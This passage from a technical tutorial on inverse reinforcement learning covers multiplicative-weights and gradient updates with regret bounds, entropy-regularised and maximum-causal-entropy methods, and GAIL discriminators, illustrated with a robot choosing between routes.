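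The proof assumes that some policy attains the estimate of μE exactly. If the estimate is an average over a few lucky trips, there may be no such policy. For that case, Abbeel and Ng prove convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

A more practical weakness is that these updates measure straight-line distance, which depends on the units of the features. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that the designer must know each feature's correct scale, which is often unrealistic. If an engineer multiplied the robot's pedestrian score by ten, the nearest mixture of A and B would take B on about 70 per cent of trips instead of half, although the routes had not changed.

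### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire use an update designed for weights on the simplex. It comes from an algorithm by Freund and Schapire for playing repeated games, and it runs for K rounds, with K chosen in advance.

1. Give each of the k features the weight 1/k.
2. Train a best response to the weighted reward and measure its feature expectations.
3. For each feature, compute the learner's lead over the expert and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so that 0 is the largest possible deficit. Multiply the feature's weight by β raised to this power, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 log k / K)).
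4. Divide the weights by their sum, and return to step 2.
5. After K rounds, return the mixture that uses each of the K policies with equal probability.

Since β is below 1, a feature loses the most weight when the learner is far ahead of the expert on it, and that weight moves to the features where the learner is behind. In the robot's case, equal weights make C the best route in the first round. The learner then matches the expert on both features, so the weights never change.

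If the only error comes from stopping after finitely many rounds, Syed and Schapire's bound is about 40 log k/(ε(1 − γ))² rounds. It grows with log k, while Abbeel and Ng's grows with k log k. Going from 64 features to 4,096 doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by at least 64. With few features, the large constant cancels this advantage.

The resulting policy can also beat the expert, as the robot did on the cycle path. Syed and Schapire define the value of the game as

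v* = maximum over mixtures of the minimum over weights of w·(μ(mixture) − μE)

which is the lead over the expert that a learner can guarantee without knowing the weights. It is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the weights are chosen first and the learner replies, and a learner who already knows the weights can always do at least as well as the expert. After enough rounds the algorithm's mixture earns at least the expert's return plus v* − ε. On the robot's three original routes v* is 0. With the cycle path it is 0.2.

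Syed and Schapire tested this in a small driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. The policy learned by the projection method had the same collision rate, while the one learned by multiplicative weights drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, hitting other cars 2.23 times a second and leaving the road 8 times a second. The projection policy matched both rates. The multiplicative weights policy drove at medium speed, without hitting other cars or leaving the road.

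The improvement came from the signs of the features, which the designer had supplied, and not from the demonstrations. With μE set to zero, the algorithm needs no expert, and in the simulator this version also drove at medium speed without a collision. A wrong sign would have pushed the car just as strongly towards bad driving. Syed and Schapire recommend that a designer who is unsure of a sign include both the feature and its negative. This forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

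### Gradient ascent on the weights

The simplest update moves the weights a little in the direction that would have increased the latest gap:

wᵢ₊₁ = project( wᵢ + η(μE − μᵢ) )

The step size η is a small positive number, and "project" means replacing a result that falls outside the reward class with the nearest point inside it. If the learner kept less distance from pedestrians than the expert did, the update increases the weight on distance.

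The standard way to judge such a rule is by its regret, which here is the total gap that the best single reward would have exposed over K rounds, minus the total gap that the chosen rewards did expose:

regret = maxᵤ Σᵢ u·(μE − μᵢ) − Σᵢ wᵢ·(μE − μᵢ)

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, regret/K, shrinks to zero as K grows. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a short proof for projected gradient steps. Write gᵢ for μE − μᵢ, pick any fixed candidate u, and follow the distance from the current weights to u:

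‖wᵢ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wᵢ + ηgᵢ − u‖² = ‖wᵢ − u‖² − 2η(u − wᵢ)·gᵢ + η²‖gᵢ‖²

The inequality holds because projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. Rearranging gives

(u − wᵢ)·gᵢ ≤ ( ‖wᵢ − u‖² − ‖wᵢ₊₁ − u‖² ) / 2η + (η/2)‖gᵢ‖²

The left side is the extra gap that u would have exposed in round i. Whenever it is large, the weights must move closer to u, and they can do that only so many times. Adding up all K rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last. If every candidate is within R of the starting weights, and no gᵢ is longer than G, then

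regret ≤ R²/(2η) + ηG²K/2

A large η makes the weights adapt quickly but overshoot, while a small η reduces overshooting but slows adaptation. The best compromise is η = R/(G√K), which gives a total regret of at most RG√K and an average regret of at most RG/√K per round. Bringing this average below ε takes (RG/ε)² rounds. With R = 1 and G equal to the diagonal √k/(1 − γ), this is k/((1 − γ)ε)² rounds, which matches the count for the projection update except that it lacks the logarithmic factor.

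The proof makes no assumption about how the gᵢ arise. This matters here because the learner trains on wᵢ before μᵢ is measured, so each gᵢ depends on the weights. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that no update rule can improve on order RG√K in the worst case. Its proof chooses the losses by coin toss, so no rule can predict the next one. A learner that trains on each reward is much more predictable than a coin, so progress is often faster than the bound guarantees.

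The algorithm also doesn't need exact values of μᵢ. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same update with estimates from sampled trips. Each trip continues with probability γ at every step and otherwise stops. It therefore reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the plain sum of its features equals the discounted sum in expectation. The expected regret still grows only as √K.

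### What each assumption is for

**The reward class must be convex.** Suppose the robot's class contained only the two weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting from (1, 0), the robot takes A, and a step with η = 0.5 leads to (0.85, 0.35). The nearest member of the class is still (1, 0), so the algorithm stays there forever, the robot keeps driving through the square, and the regret grows by 1 every round. Adding the mixtures of the two weightings fixes this without weakening the guarantee, because a linear gap is always largest at one of the original two.

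**The loss must be convex in the parameters.** The loss for the reward update is the negative of the gap. It is linear when the rewards are linear, so the proof above could use (u − wᵢ)·gᵢ directly. The same proof works for a curved convex loss, with gᵢ as the negative gradient, because a convex function never lies below its tangent. It fails for other losses. Suppose the simplex weights are described by a single number θ between −1 and 1, as (1 − θ², θ²), with the same rewards as before. At θ = 0 the robot takes A, and the gap is θ² − 0.3, which has zero slope there. Gradient ascent therefore never leaves θ = 0, although θ = 1 would give a gap of 0.7. So whether the loss is convex depends on how the designer parameterises the rewards as well as on which rewards are in the class.

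Whether the problem is convex also depends on what the algorithm compares. The largest return that any policy can earn under a reward is a maximum of linear functions of that reward, so it is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the expert's return, which is linear. An algorithm can instead compare actions, by fitting a reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this problem is generally not convex when the environment is random. Neu and Szepesvári also compare actions, choosing the reward whose near-optimal policy best matches what the expert did in each state. Their method was more reliable than some earlier ones in two artificial tasks, but they had to deal with a map from rewards to policies that has kinks and sends many rewards to the same policy.

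**The class must have a finite radius R.** Doubling the weights doubles every gap, so with unbounded weights even a tiny gap would make the learner's worst-case gap infinite, and no finite number of rounds could close it.

**The gap must be Lipschitz in the parameters.** G bounds how fast the gap can change as the parameters change. *Online Learning* proves that, for a convex function, this is equivalent to bounding the length of its gradients. If moving the parameters by a distance d changes the reward of each state-action pair by at most Ld, then each return changes by at most Ld/(1 − γ), so G is at most 2L/(1 − γ). Without such a bound, as when trips never end and there is no discount, one round can move the parameters arbitrarily far and undo all earlier progress. The reward can still drop sharply at a kerb, which the Lipschitz condition on states and actions does not allow.

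Neu and Szepesvári prove that the best achievable return is then also Lipschitz in the parameters, with constant L/(1 − γ). The best policy can still change abruptly. When routes A and B are tied for best, even the smallest shift in the robot's weights can switch it to a route on the other side of town. If only one route is free of roadworks, a slight shift doesn't change the robot's route, even when the weights favour speed and distance almost equally.

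The bound for multiplicative weights has the same form but uses other measures of distance. It replaces R² with log k, the largest relative entropy (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between any weights on the simplex and equal weights. It replaces G with the largest difference on any single feature, which doesn't grow with the number of features. These replacements explain the improvement from k to log k.

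Small steps matter as well, because jumping in each round to whichever reward would have exposed the largest total gap so far, a rule known as follow-the-leader, can fail. *Online Learning* gives a counterexample in which the choice is a number x between −1 and 1 and the losses are −0.5x, then x, −x, x and so on. From the second round, the leader is always at the wrong end and loses 1 per round, while staying at 0 would lose nothing. Reacting only to the learner's latest policy can also fail, as it did when the robot switched endlessly between A and B. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests multiplicative weights as a remedy.

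### From low regret to a small gap

Low regret is a statement about the rewards the algorithm chose. To turn it into a statement about the true reward, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, split the gap in two. Let gapᵢ(r) be the expert's return minus the return of policy i under reward r, let r* be the true reward, and let rᵢ be the reward in round i. The final learner is an equal mixture of the K policies, so its gap is the average of theirs. Adding and subtracting gapᵢ(rᵢ) gives

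true gap = (1/K) Σᵢ [ gapᵢ(r*) − gapᵢ(rᵢ) ] + (1/K) Σᵢ gapᵢ(rᵢ)

The first sum is the reward error, the amount by which the chosen rewards understated the true gap. If the true reward is in the class, it can't have exposed more than the best candidate in hindsight, so the reward error is at most regret/K. The second sum is the policy error, the average gap under the rewards the learner trained on. A best response is at least as good as the expert under its own reward, so with best responses the policy error is at most zero. Together,

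true gap ≤ RG/√K

If each policy falls short of a best response by at most some amount, the bound rises by that amount. Replacing μE with an estimate adds at most twice the estimate's Euclidean error when the weight vectors have Euclidean norm at most 1. The same argument works for any candidate reward in place of r*, so the bound applies to the largest gap over the class of rewards.

Both terms are necessary. If the robot trained on speed alone in every round, it would take A every time and beat the expert by 0.3 under that reward, giving a policy error of −0.3. But the reward error would be 0.5, and the true gap would be 0.2.

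*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two ingredients but only requires the policies to do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards. This is a much weaker requirement than being optimal for each reward, and it can greatly reduce the practice needed. For reward classes or losses that are not convex, Xu and colleagues point to follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the past losses before picking the leader and also achieves an average regret of order 1/√K. However, it has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem in every round, which can be very hard.

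### The robot's run in numbers

In this example, the weights can have length at most 1 and start at (0, 0), with η = 0.5. Every route is worth 0 in the first round, and the learner breaks the tie by choosing A. The learner's difference from the expert is (−0.3, 0.7), and multiplying it by η gives the new weights, (−0.15, 0.35).

| Round | Weights | Route taken | Gap under these weights | Gap under the true weights |
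|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.15, 0.35) | B | −0.21 | 0.2 |
| 3 onwards | (0.2, 0.2) | C | 0 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the learner matches the expert, so the weights stop changing. The true gaps add up to 0.4, so the mixture of all K policies has a gap of 0.4/K, or 0.004 after 100 rounds. The 0.004 is the sum of a reward error of 0.0061 and a policy error of −0.0021.

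With R = 1 and G = 0.762, the bound RG/√K is 0.076 at K = 100. This assumes the best step size, 0.131. At η = 0.5, the formula R²/(2η) + ηG²K/2, divided by K, gives 0.155. The choice of step size doesn't change the robot's routes, because the weights start at zero and never reach the edge of the ball, so a smaller step only scales them down. The bound is loose almost entirely because it allows for a difference of length G in each of the 100 rounds, when only two rounds had any difference. Including only those two rounds in the sum and replacing R with the distance from the starting weights to the true weights lowers the bound to 0.0079.

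The robot's last policy happens to be the right one, but the guarantee covers only the mixture. Suppose roadworks close the side street and the expert tosses a coin to choose between A and B, so that μE = (0.5, 0.5). The weights go from (0, 0) to (−0.25, 0.25) and back, and the robot alternates between the two routes for as long as the algorithm runs. After any even number of rounds, the mixture matches the expert exactly. A robot that kept only its latest policy would always take A or always take B. If it took B and the true weights were (0.8, 0.2), it would earn 0.2 per trip, compared with the expert's 0.5.

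## Regularising the policy and the reward

A best response commits fully to one option, so the robot kept switching between routes A and B when roadworks closed the side street and the expert chose between them by coin toss. Adding a small bonus for randomness (entropy) removes these jumps. Each reward then has exactly one optimal policy, which changes smoothly with the reward weights, and finding a reward means minimising a single convex function.

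### One optimal policy for each reward

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If a policy takes route i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is 0 for a robot that always takes the same route, and log 3, or about 1.1, for one that takes each of three routes equally often. In a longer task, H(π) adds up the entropy of the action choices over all the steps. Entropy regularisation adds this quantity to the return, with a strength β (unrelated to the β in multiplicative weights):

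Jβ(π, r) = J(π, r) + βH(π)

For a single choice, let vᵢ be the value of route i. Maximising Σ pᵢvᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over probabilities that sum to 1 gives

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β)

Entropy is strictly concave, so this policy, called soft-optimal, is the only one that maximises the regularised return. The maximum is β log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β), a smoothed version of the largest value. With the side street closed and β = 0.1, weights of (0.51, 0.49) make the robot take A on 55 per cent of trips instead of all of them. With equal weights it chooses A with probability one half, as the expert does, so matching the expert no longer requires a mixture of policies.

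In a task with several steps, the same formula applies in each state, working backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β), π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Here s′ is the next state. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derive this recursion and note that replacing the smoothed maximum with an ordinary one gives the standard method for computing an optimal policy.

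Economists derived the same probabilities from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, dynamic discrete choice models assume that people always choose their best option, but that the researcher sees only part of the information they act on. If the unseen part follows a particular distribution, the choices look random to the researcher, with these same probabilities. Randomness in demonstrations can therefore reflect either mistakes or good reasons that the recording left out.

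### A single convex loss

The performance-gap game looks for the policy whose worst gap is smallest. With a convex, bounded reward class, the order of the two players can be reversed, and the reward that solves the regularised game is the one that minimises

L(r) = maxπ Jβ(π, r) − J(expert, r)

The loss is the optimal regularised return minus the expert's return. Including the expert's entropy would only add a constant. The entropy bonus is constant for each fixed policy, so the loss is convex for the same reason as without the bonus.

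For linear rewards, the gradient is the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's:

∇L(w) = μ(πw) − μE

where πw is the soft-optimal policy for weights w. In the robot's case the first term of the loss is β log Σᵢ exp(w·φᵢ/β), where φᵢ holds the scores of route i, and its derivative is Σᵢ pᵢφᵢ, the learner's average scores. The same holds in longer tasks. Changing the weights also changes the policy, but at the maximum a small change of policy has no first-order effect on the regularised return, so only the direct effect of the weights remains. A downhill step adds η(μE − μ(πw)) to the weights, which is the gradient update of the previous section with a soft-optimal policy in place of a best response.

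The bonus also prevents the useless answer of a reward that is zero everywhere. Suppose the expert takes C on 80 per cent of trips and A and B on 10 per cent each, so that μE = (0.66, 0.66). Without a bonus, any non-zero weights make some route strictly better than this mixture, while zero weights make every policy optimal, so zero weights best account for the expert's behaviour. With β above 0, zero weights make the learner choose all three routes equally often. This does not match the expert, so the gradient moves the weights away from zero.

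### The robot's weights

The expert treats A and B alike, so both weights must have the same value, x. Routes A and B are worth x and C is worth 1.4x, so the learner chooses C more often than A by a factor of exp(0.4x/β). The expert chooses C eight times as often as A. For the learner to match the expert, 0.4x/β must equal ln 8 ≈ 2.08, which gives weights of about (0.52, 0.52) at β = 0.1.

| Weights | Learner takes C | Learner's minus expert's score on each feature | Loss |
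|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33% | −0.093 | 0.110 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 58% | −0.045 | 0.075 |
| (0.52, 0.52) | 80% | 0 | 0.064 |
| (1, 1) | 96% | +0.033 | 0.084 |

Without a bonus, doubling all the weights doesn't change which policy is best, so their size can't be inferred from behaviour. With a bonus, larger weights make the learner more consistent, so the expert's rate of deviation determines the ratio of the weights to β, but not the weights themselves. At β = 0.2 the same demonstrations give weights of (1.04, 1.04) and the same policy, so the designer sets the scale by choosing β. The estimate at β = 0.1 is close to the operator's true weights of (0.5, 0.5) because the expert's deviations happen to suit that β and are balanced between A and B. An expert following the true weights at that β would take C on 79 per cent of trips.

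Even at a fixed β, different rewards can have the same soft-optimal policy in longer tasks. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of these rewards.

### Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

This approach began with a different problem, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over routes can have the same feature expectations as the expert. Suppose the town has a fourth route, D, that scores (0.5, 0.5). A robot that takes C on 80 per cent of trips and D on the rest matches (0.66, 0.66), as the expert's own mixture does. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference beyond what the features require. In this example, that distribution takes C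 on 80 per cent of trips and splits the rest equally between A, B and D, which are equally valuable.

The reward weights come out of this problem as Lagrange multipliers, the prices that an optimiser attaches to constraints. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the derivation. To maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μE, one forms

H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μE)

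then maximises over policies and minimises over θ. Multiplying by β and writing w for βθ turns this into the loss L(w). Matching the expert as randomly as possible and minimising the convex loss are therefore the same problem, provided the weights are free to take the values that matching requires.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 22 features describing roads and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under their model covered 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 75.3 per cent for a maximum-margin method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. A model that assigned probabilities street by street came close, at 77.7 per cent, but it can favour one of several equally good routes. If three such routes lead to a destination and two of them begin on the same street, it gives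 the third a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

The 2008 method handles random transitions only approximately, by assuming that they have little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show why maximising the entropy of whole paths is a mistake when transitions are random. The entropy of a path is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours policies that go where outcomes are unpredictable. If two streets have the same average value but a lorry blocks one on three days in ten, maximising path entropy would send a robot down the unreliable street on 65 per cent of trips.

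The 2010 paper replaces path entropy with causal entropy, the H(π) defined above, which measures only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. In a simulated helicopter task, Ziebart and colleagues trained on five deliberately noisy recordings of hovering. No cost function made the recorded flights optimal, and the controller from a maximum-margin method performed poorly. The causal-entropy model matches the demonstrated performance by design, and the optimal controller for its learned cost often did better than the demonstrations.

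### The relation to maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probabilistic model. Here it means choosing the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. For one recorded trip on route i, the formula for pᵢ gives

−β log pᵢ = β log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/β) − vᵢ

The right-hand side is the min-max loss for that trip, so the two methods are identical for the robot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what happens in general:

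loss on the recorded trips + average luck = β × average negative log-likelihood

The luck in a trip is the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′)] over its transitions, counting the draw of the starting state as a transition. Each term measures how much better the new state was than expected. Luck averages to zero over all the trips the expert might make, so the two methods agree with unlimited demonstrations. They also agree on any finite set of demonstrations if nothing in the environment is random. Otherwise, the luck in the recorded trips rarely cancels exactly.

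The extra term can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex. V is a convex function of the reward, but luck is the difference between two convex functions, which need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with two states, two actions and one recorded trip. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one setting of the reward parameters, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, so a search that only goes downhill can get stuck on the wrong side of the hump. The min-max loss stays convex on the same data.

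The min-max loss is convex, but it has a statistical disadvantage because it treats luck in the recordings as part of the expert's performance. This is how one demonstration on a lorry day misled the robot earlier. The likelihood loss depends only on how probable the expert's actions were in the recorded states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood loss to use demonstrations more efficiently in random environments when the reward class can explain the expert. It is not known whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in that setting, even for small problems.

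Behaviour cloning, which fits a class of policies by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to minimising the same min-max loss over rewards of the form β log p(a|s), with one reward for each candidate policy p.

### Why some errors fall as 1/n

For linear rewards, the demonstrations enter the loss only through the estimate of μE. An error in this estimate adds a small linear term to the loss, which moves the minimum by an amount proportional to the error. Since the loss is curved around its minimum, the true loss at the shifted point is higher only by an amount proportional to the square of the error. With n demonstrations the estimation error is of order 1/√n, so the excess loss is of order 1/n. Earlier analyses bounded the excess loss by the size of the linear term and so obtained a bound of order 1/√n.

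A policy's shortfall from the optimal regularised return equals β times the relative entropy between its trips and those of the soft-optimal policy. So if some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the relative entropy between the expert's trips and the learner's falls as 1/n, as the excess loss does. The same identity helps explain an earlier result by Renard and colleagues. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² simulator samples to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, but 1/ε⁴ to bring the learner's policy within ε of the expert's in total variation, because total variation is bounded by the square root of relative entropy.

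For the robot's 80–10–10 expert, the average excess loss is about 0.001 after 100 demonstrations and 0.00025 after 400. This loss falls as 1/n, while the error in the weights falls more slowly, as 1/√n. After 100 demonstrations, the typical error is about 0.125 in the sum of the two weights and 0.045 in their difference. The sum is harder to estimate because the loss is much flatter in that direction.

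Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the 1/n rates under these conditions:

- The rewards are linear in a fixed list of bounded features, with weights of bounded length, and β is fixed and positive.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction, so every change of weights has some effect on behaviour.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the loss is flatter.

They do not require the demonstrations to cover every state or the expert to be soft-optimal for some reward in the class. If the expert is not soft-optimal for any of these rewards, the learner approaches the best available approximation at the same rate, but the distance from that approximation to the expert remains.

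The lower bound applies to deterministic environments with an expert the class can explain. There, no estimator can reduce the squared error, weighted by the curvature of the loss, below order βd/n for d features, even if the true weights are already known to within a small neighbourhood. The upper bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, but the two bounds can differ in random environments.

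The plain performance gap still does not fall as 1/n, because it is proportional to the error in the feature expectations, not to its square. Under the operator's true weights, the robot's return typically differs from the expert's by 0.008 after 100 demonstrations and 0.004 after 400. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the plain gap has a term of order 1/√n and another equal to β times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies.

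More demonstrations do not reduce the entropy term. Suppose the expert always takes C, β is 0.1 and the weights have length at most 1. The weights that minimise the loss are then about (0.71, 0.71). With these weights, the learner takes C on 89 per cent of trips and earns about 0.02 less than the expert under the true weights, however many trips the expert records. Shrinking β in proportion to 1/√n keeps the whole bound at order 1/√n.

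### Penalising the reward as well

The entropy bonus smooths the learner's response to the reward, but the reward can still jump in response to the learner. If each route can have any reward between −1 and 1, the worst candidate goes to these extremes even when the expert's and learner's frequencies differ by a thousandth. A quadratic penalty makes large rewards costly. At each step it subtracts

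(α/2) × [ ω × (expert's average of r²) + (1 − ω) × (learner's average of r²) ]

from the gap that the reward is chosen to maximise. The strength α is positive, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the expert's visits count. If the reward can take a separate value for each state-action pair, the best choice against a fixed learner is

r = (dE − dL) / ( α(ωdE + (1 − ω)dL) )

where dE and dL are the expert's and learner's visit frequencies. Take α = 2 and ω = 0.5. Against a learner that uses all three routes equally, the 80–10–10 expert gives C a reward of 0.41 and A and B −0.54 each. Once the learner takes C on 79 per cent of trips and splits the rest equally, the rewards shrink to 0.006 and −0.024. The penalty limits the size of the reward but not how sharply it changes between neighbouring states, so it does not replace an input-Lipschitz condition.

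Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, combine this penalty with regularisation of the policy in an algorithm called Dually Regularized AIL, where AIL stands for adversarial imitation learning, another name for training a policy against a reward that separates it from the expert. In place of entropy they penalise the policy's relative entropy from a reference policy, which could be a behaviour-cloned one. With a uniform reference this amounts to the entropy bonus. Each of the K rounds has four steps:

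1. Estimate the value of each action under the current reward by regression on all past transitions, adding a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. The reward includes a correction for the learner's share of the quadratic penalty.
2. Form the new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probabilities by exp(Q/β) and rescaling them.
3. Run this policy for one trip.
4. Update the reward using that trip and the N demonstrations, in steps that get smaller as data accumulate.

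The output is an equal mixture of the K policies, together with the average reward.

With both regularisation strengths fixed, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. The quadratic penalty adds curvature, so the regret of the reward updates grows roughly as log K rather than the √K obtained with linear losses. The curvature also offsets much of the sampling error, even though every round reuses the same demonstrations. Regularising the policy makes the loss from an inaccurate value estimate proportional to the square of the inaccuracy. The proof assumes a convex reward class of limited complexity and a regression class rich enough to represent the values that arise under every candidate reward.

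The error in this bound is a regularised gap, which measures how far the learner and the reward are from an equilibrium of the game with both penalties included. It can be zero when the plain performance gap is not. For example, if the expert always takes C and the reference policy is uniform, with α and ω as before, the regularised gap is zero at the exact equilibrium, but the robot still does not take C on about 1 per cent of trips for β = 0.1 and about a third of trips for β = 0.5. With β = 0.5, it loses 0.065 under the true weights.

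Over T steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the two gaps are related by

plain gap ≤ regularised gap + αT/2 + β × (relative entropy of the expert from the reference)

because the learner could always switch to the expert's policy, which makes the regularised objective at most zero. Reducing α and β shrinks the last two terms, but the bound on the regularised gap contains factors of 1/α and 1/β. If K and N grow together, shrinking both strengths as 1/√K balances these effects and leaves a plain gap of order 1/√K, the same rate as without regularisation. Zhou and colleagues accordingly state that their result does not contradict the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues, which concern the plain gap.

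## Using a neural network as the reward

A linear reward can combine only the features the designer has listed, and if an important one is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. A neural network can build its own features from raw states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles, so most practical methods use one as the reward. However, this means the reward update is no longer a convex problem.

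The performance gap is the sum over all state-action pairs of (dE − dL) × r(s, a), where dE and dL are the expert's and learner's visit frequencies. The gap is linear in the reward's values, whatever produces them. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and the reward's values are not linear in the parameters. For example, a network with one hidden unit could compute r(x) = u·tanh(vx), where tanh is an S-shaped function and x is 1 on the side street and 0 on the robot's other routes. If the expert takes C and the learner takes A, the gap is u·tanh(v). The parameters (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a gap of 0.76, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives 0. The loss is the negative of the gap, so it is higher at the midpoint than at either end and cannot be convex. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero in every direction, so gradient ascent on the gap that starts there never moves.

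The regret proof for gradient ascent used the tangent at the current weights to bound how much larger a gap between expert and learner any other reward could have exposed. For a network, the tangent describes only nearby parameters, so it can't rule out a much better reward far away. The true gap still splits into a reward error and a policy error, because the split doesn't rely on convexity, but the proof no longer bounds the reward error.

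### The optimisation oracle

For this case Xu and colleagues fall back on follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round the algorithm draws a random vector σ and picks the parameters θ that maximise

(total gap over all earlier rounds under θ) + σ·θ

With the noise, the leader rarely switches between nearly tied candidates. The 1/√K bound on the average regret requires bounded parameters and a performance gap that is Lipschitz in them.

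The proof also assumes an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best parameters or nearly the best. No known method does this for neural networks in general, and in the worst case the problem is intractable even for very small ones. Gradient training stops wherever small changes no longer help, and the run gives no way to tell whether a better reward exists elsewhere. If training misses the reward that shows the largest gap, the learner can seem to match the expert even though a reward the network could represent still separates them. Xu and colleagues replace the oracle with stochastic gradient steps in their implementation, which outperformed earlier methods on several simulated control tasks. Approximate training can therefore work well, but the regret in such a run remains unknown.

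### From a convex penalty to a discriminator

The best-known neural method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the class of all possible rewards, where closing the gap means matching the visit frequencies in the demonstrations exactly. With finite recordings, the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that they happen to miss. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a penalty ψ(r) from the gap and measure the distance between expert and learner as

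max over r of [ Σ (dE − dL) r − ψ(r) ]

The penalty must be convex in the reward's values but need not be convex in the network's parameters. If the penalty is zero inside a reward class and infinite outside it, the distance between learner and expert is the largest performance gap over that class. Ho and Ermon prove that minimising this distance, with an entropy bonus for the policy, gives the same policy as first finding the penalised reward and then training on it, so one can skip the search for a final reward.

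Their own penalty allows only positive rewards, and it becomes very large if a pair that the expert visits has a reward near zero:

ψ(r) = Σ dE [ r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ) ]

When this goes into the distance, the two terms dE·r cancel, which leaves Σ [ dE log(1 − e⁻ʳ) − dL r ]. Now write D for 1 − e⁻ʳ. This number lies between 0 and 1, and r = −log(1 − D), so the distance becomes

max over D of Σ [ dE log D + dL log(1 − D) ]

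This is a classification problem. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert and not the learner. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that it came from the learner.) Its standard loss is the same expression with the sign reversed:

L = −E[log D on the expert's pairs] − E[log(1 − D) on the learner's pairs]

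For each pair, the best estimate is D = dE/(dE + dL), which makes the distance equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2. The divergence here is the sum of the relative entropies of the two occupancy measures with respect to their average, and it is zero only when they are identical. In that case the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and its loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. Software that averages the two terms gives 0.693.

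Suppose the robot's expert takes C on 80 per cent of trips and A and B on 10 per cent each, while the learner takes each equally often. The best discriminator, D, outputs 0.71 for C and 0.23 for A and B. Its loss is 1.155, so the divergence is 1.386 − 1.155 = 0.231. The table compares three of the ways researchers turn D into a reward.

| Reward | Route C | Route A or B | Any route, once expert and learner are indistinguishable |
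|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.88 | −1.20 | 0 |
| log D | −0.35 | −1.47 | −0.69 |

All three rank the routes in the same order. The second is the logit, which for the best discriminator equals log(dE/dL). The choice of formula is still open, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better functions of the logit.

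A small divergence limits the performance gap. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that no gap exceeds the square root of the divergence, which is 0.48 here. The largest actual gap is 0.47. However, a trained discriminator gives only a lower estimate of the divergence, because a better one might have found a larger difference. A loss near 1.386 can therefore result from a poor discriminator as well as from a good learner.

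In each round, GAIL records some trips with the current policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator's parameters instead of fully optimising them, and then takes a small policy step under the new reward. Ho and Ermon's theory covers the penalty and the divergence but doesn't show that this alternation between two networks converges.

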